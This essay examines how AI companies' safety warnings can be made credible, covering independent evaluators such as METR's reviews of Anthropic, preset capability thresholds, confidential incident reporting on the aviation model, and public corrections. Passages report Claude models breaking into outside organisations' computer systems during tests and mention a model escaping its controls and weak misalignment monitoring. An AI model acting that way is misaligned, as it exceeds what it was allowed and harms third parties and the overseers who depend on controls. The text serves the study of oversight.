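An outside evaluator's agreement is informative only if the evaluator might have disagreed. In the worked example, a listener who has already heard one false alarm puts the chance of real danger at 9% after the next warning. Suppose an evaluator confirms 80% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones. Its agreement would raise the listener's estimate to 43%. If the evaluator was biased towards the company and confirmed 60% of imaginary dangers, the estimate would rise to only 11%.

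The best evidence on keeping evaluators honest comes from Gujarat, India, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

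Unlike the reformed system in Gujarat, Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit METR lets the company choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees. The terms have changed quickly, though.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
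| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact anything non-public, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Terms announced on 15 October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | No veto, and redactions only in categories set in advance |

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker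 than the public evidence suggested.

That review confirmed a reassurance, but the November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closer to confirming an alarm. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, his first concern was that AI was speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The evaluators complained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

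That reason is believable, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research. But a company could give the same reason for redacting evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An estimate of doubled progress, published shortly before a share sale, could also attract investors.

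In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of the models they sell. It also received $10 million from a programme financed by a foundation whose funding came mainly from Anthropic investors. Gyges suspects that the foundation meant the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. The strongest objection is that Anthropic, unlike a bank with its regulator, can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

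There is evidence that METR does not simply approve what it is shown. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not support the report's conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

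METR therefore seems free to criticise, but only what it sees. Partway through the November work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

The new terms should help. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. But Anthropic can still choose who evaluates it. Companies could fix that by following Gujarat's example and drawing evaluators by lot, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already shown that they will take part in a shared exercise by joining a METR pilot in early 2026. METR's *Frontier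 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Random assignment would show whether evaluators became more accurate. To find out whether the public believed them, researchers would have to show people the same AI warning unconfirmed, confirmed by an evaluator the company chose, and confirmed by one chosen at random.

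### Thresholds set in advance

A company that can sound an alarm whenever it likes can wait until the alarm is useful to it. Requiring it to warn when, and only when, a model crosses a published threshold gives it less choice over timing. In the worked example, if a threshold forced a strategic source to warn in 90% of emergencies and at most 15% of quiet periods, its first warning would raise the listener's belief to 30% instead of 18%, nearly as much as a warning from a source known to be honest.

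Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published broadly similar safety frameworks. Each names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes what level of each would be too dangerous. The company tests its new models against those levels. If a model reaches one, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

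Famine warnings show that a fixed threshold can delay a warning. UN agencies and charities share a scale on which "famine" means that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or hunger-related disease. A charity that wants donations can't meet that standard by choosing stronger words. But because the standard includes a death rate, people are already dying by the time it is met. UN officials have said that about half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in Somalia's famine of 2011 were dead before the declaration.

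Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress avoids this delay, because an expected speed-up can meet it as well as an observed one. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

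On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

An alarm based on expectations can come early enough to be useful, but it leaves the developer much of the choice that the threshold was supposed to remove. Most of the evidence about Anthropic's next models is available only to Anthropic, so it could declare the threshold met a few months sooner or later without anyone being able to object. Even the observed speed-up leaves room for choice. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

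Anthropic made the statement in a filing for investors, which also affects its credibility. Investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate. But US law makes companies liable for materially false statements in such filings, so a lie there would carry more legal risk than a lie in an essay. However, a forecast is harder to prove false than a measurement.

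A company can also rewrite its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds revised since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may well be improvements, since old tests stop being informative once every new model passes them. But a reader who distrusts the company will wonder whether a model would have crossed the old threshold.

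A public register would help to settle suspicions that companies use safety alarms as leverage. It would hold every version of each company's thresholds, the test results for each model, and the dates on which the company declared a threshold met. After a few years, researchers could check whether declarations tended to come just before share sales or votes in Congress, and whether the abilities that companies expected had appeared. There are currently too few declarations to analyse.

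### Keeping reports away from punishment and profit

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which neither licenses pilots nor sells flights, took over collecting the reports. NASA staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually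 avoid a penalty. In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

The large number of reports doesn't prove that confidentiality prompted them. A better comparison is Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their errors confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. The new law also made it an offence not to report, which must explain some of the increase.

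The United States has no equivalent of the aviation reporting system for AI. Companies voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which in June ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models. A company that tells the center about a dangerous ability is in much the same position as a pilot confessing to the FAA. Moving the center's confidential reports to a body with no power over exports would be a simple way to copy the aviation system.

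The rest of NASA's aviation reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can hide who filed a report because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of what one unreleased model did may identify the company and perhaps the employee. The most important reports may also require government action. The FAA can wait while NASA studies a confusing chart, but no government would promise to do nothing about a model that could cause a catastrophe. The system would have to protect people for reporting while leaving officials free to deal with the danger.

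California's SB 53 will soon provide some evidence on such practices. It requires frontier AI companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general, not the emergency office, can seek fines. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. A low number of reports might mean either few incidents or companies afraid to report them, so the count would be more useful if researchers could compare it with incidents that came to light in other ways.

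Airlines also stopped using safety to sell tickets, as *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance, because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security. According to the security expert Glen Winn, the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people, persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

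Anthropic's reputation for caution reassures corporate customers, and one of its television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Gioino thinks this frightens the public about the whole industry. The bigger problem for the credibility of warnings is that when a company markets its own caution, every alarm it raises also promotes the company.

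Airlines kept quiet about safety to avoid scaring customers, and an AI company that copied only their silence would warn people less. Their cooperation out of public view is a more useful model. Since the late 1990s, US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have worked together to find the causes of accidents and agree on remedies. They later reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen by 83% in about ten years, though better equipment would have produced some of that drop anyway.

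AI companies face a legal risk in cooperating that airlines mostly avoid. Airlines share information about hazards but still compete over fares and routes. An agreement to slow down AI development would limit what the companies produce, and antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most strictly. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

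The companies may avoid joint warnings if the suit succeeds, or even if it only worries their lawyers. A joint slowdown could also be a costly signal that no company can afford to send alone. Sharing incident reports would probably be much safer legally, but details of how a model escaped its controls can also reveal how the company trained it. Anthropic's redactions in November show how closely it guards such information.

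### Ending an alarm openly

The 2023 warning about extinction from AI has no end date. Its signatories could have set a date for reviewing it and listed what they expected to see by then. A warning can also be set to expire unless its source renews it, like the bulletins that replaced America's colour-coded terror alerts. The source then has to decide again whether the danger is still there. However, people might mistake an expiry date for an all-clear, and a source can renew a warning out of habit.

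When an alarm turns out to be wrong, its source can say so and explain why. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 people, who found researchers more trustworthy and credible when the researchers criticised their own work and promised to improve it. Scientists often fear that such self-criticism will ruin their reputations. But the researchers in these studies were not suspected of having made the errors for money, and the studies did not test whether anyone acted on the researchers' next finding.

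Anthropic has published several corrections of this kind. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems in three incidents during tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. It noticed them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the error and the new search. Anthropic seems to have found the mistake because it expected outside scrutiny, before METR had reviewed anything.

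The company's August risk report contained another correction. For eleven months, Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in one of its *classifiers*, programs that screen for dangerous requests. It therefore revised an earlier, more favourable rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, called the change "quiet", although the company did disclose it. Many people could miss a correction in a 186-page document.

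In both cases, Anthropic admitted that things had been worse than it had said. That took some candour, but it is different from admitting that an alarm was exaggerated. OpenAI came closest to calling off an alarm in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and reported little sign of misuse. The US government did much less when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in July 2026, because it never published the evidence for imposing them.

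Openly explaining what went wrong works best for people who made honest mistakes. Someone who exaggerated a danger to win a contract has good reason to call it an honest mistake, and the experiment with the job candidate suggests that people accused of dishonesty gain more by denying the accusation than by apologising. A source's explanation therefore needs checking too, preferably by someone with access to its internal messages from the time.

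No trial has yet followed people from one AI alarm to the next. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who remembered a particular warning, such as the one about Mythos. They would randomly assign each person to hear nothing more about it, learn that the alarm was over, or read a full account of what the company got right and wrong. Months later, they would send everyone the same new and genuine warning, such as one to install an urgent software update. They would ask how likely each person thought the danger was, then record who installed the update.
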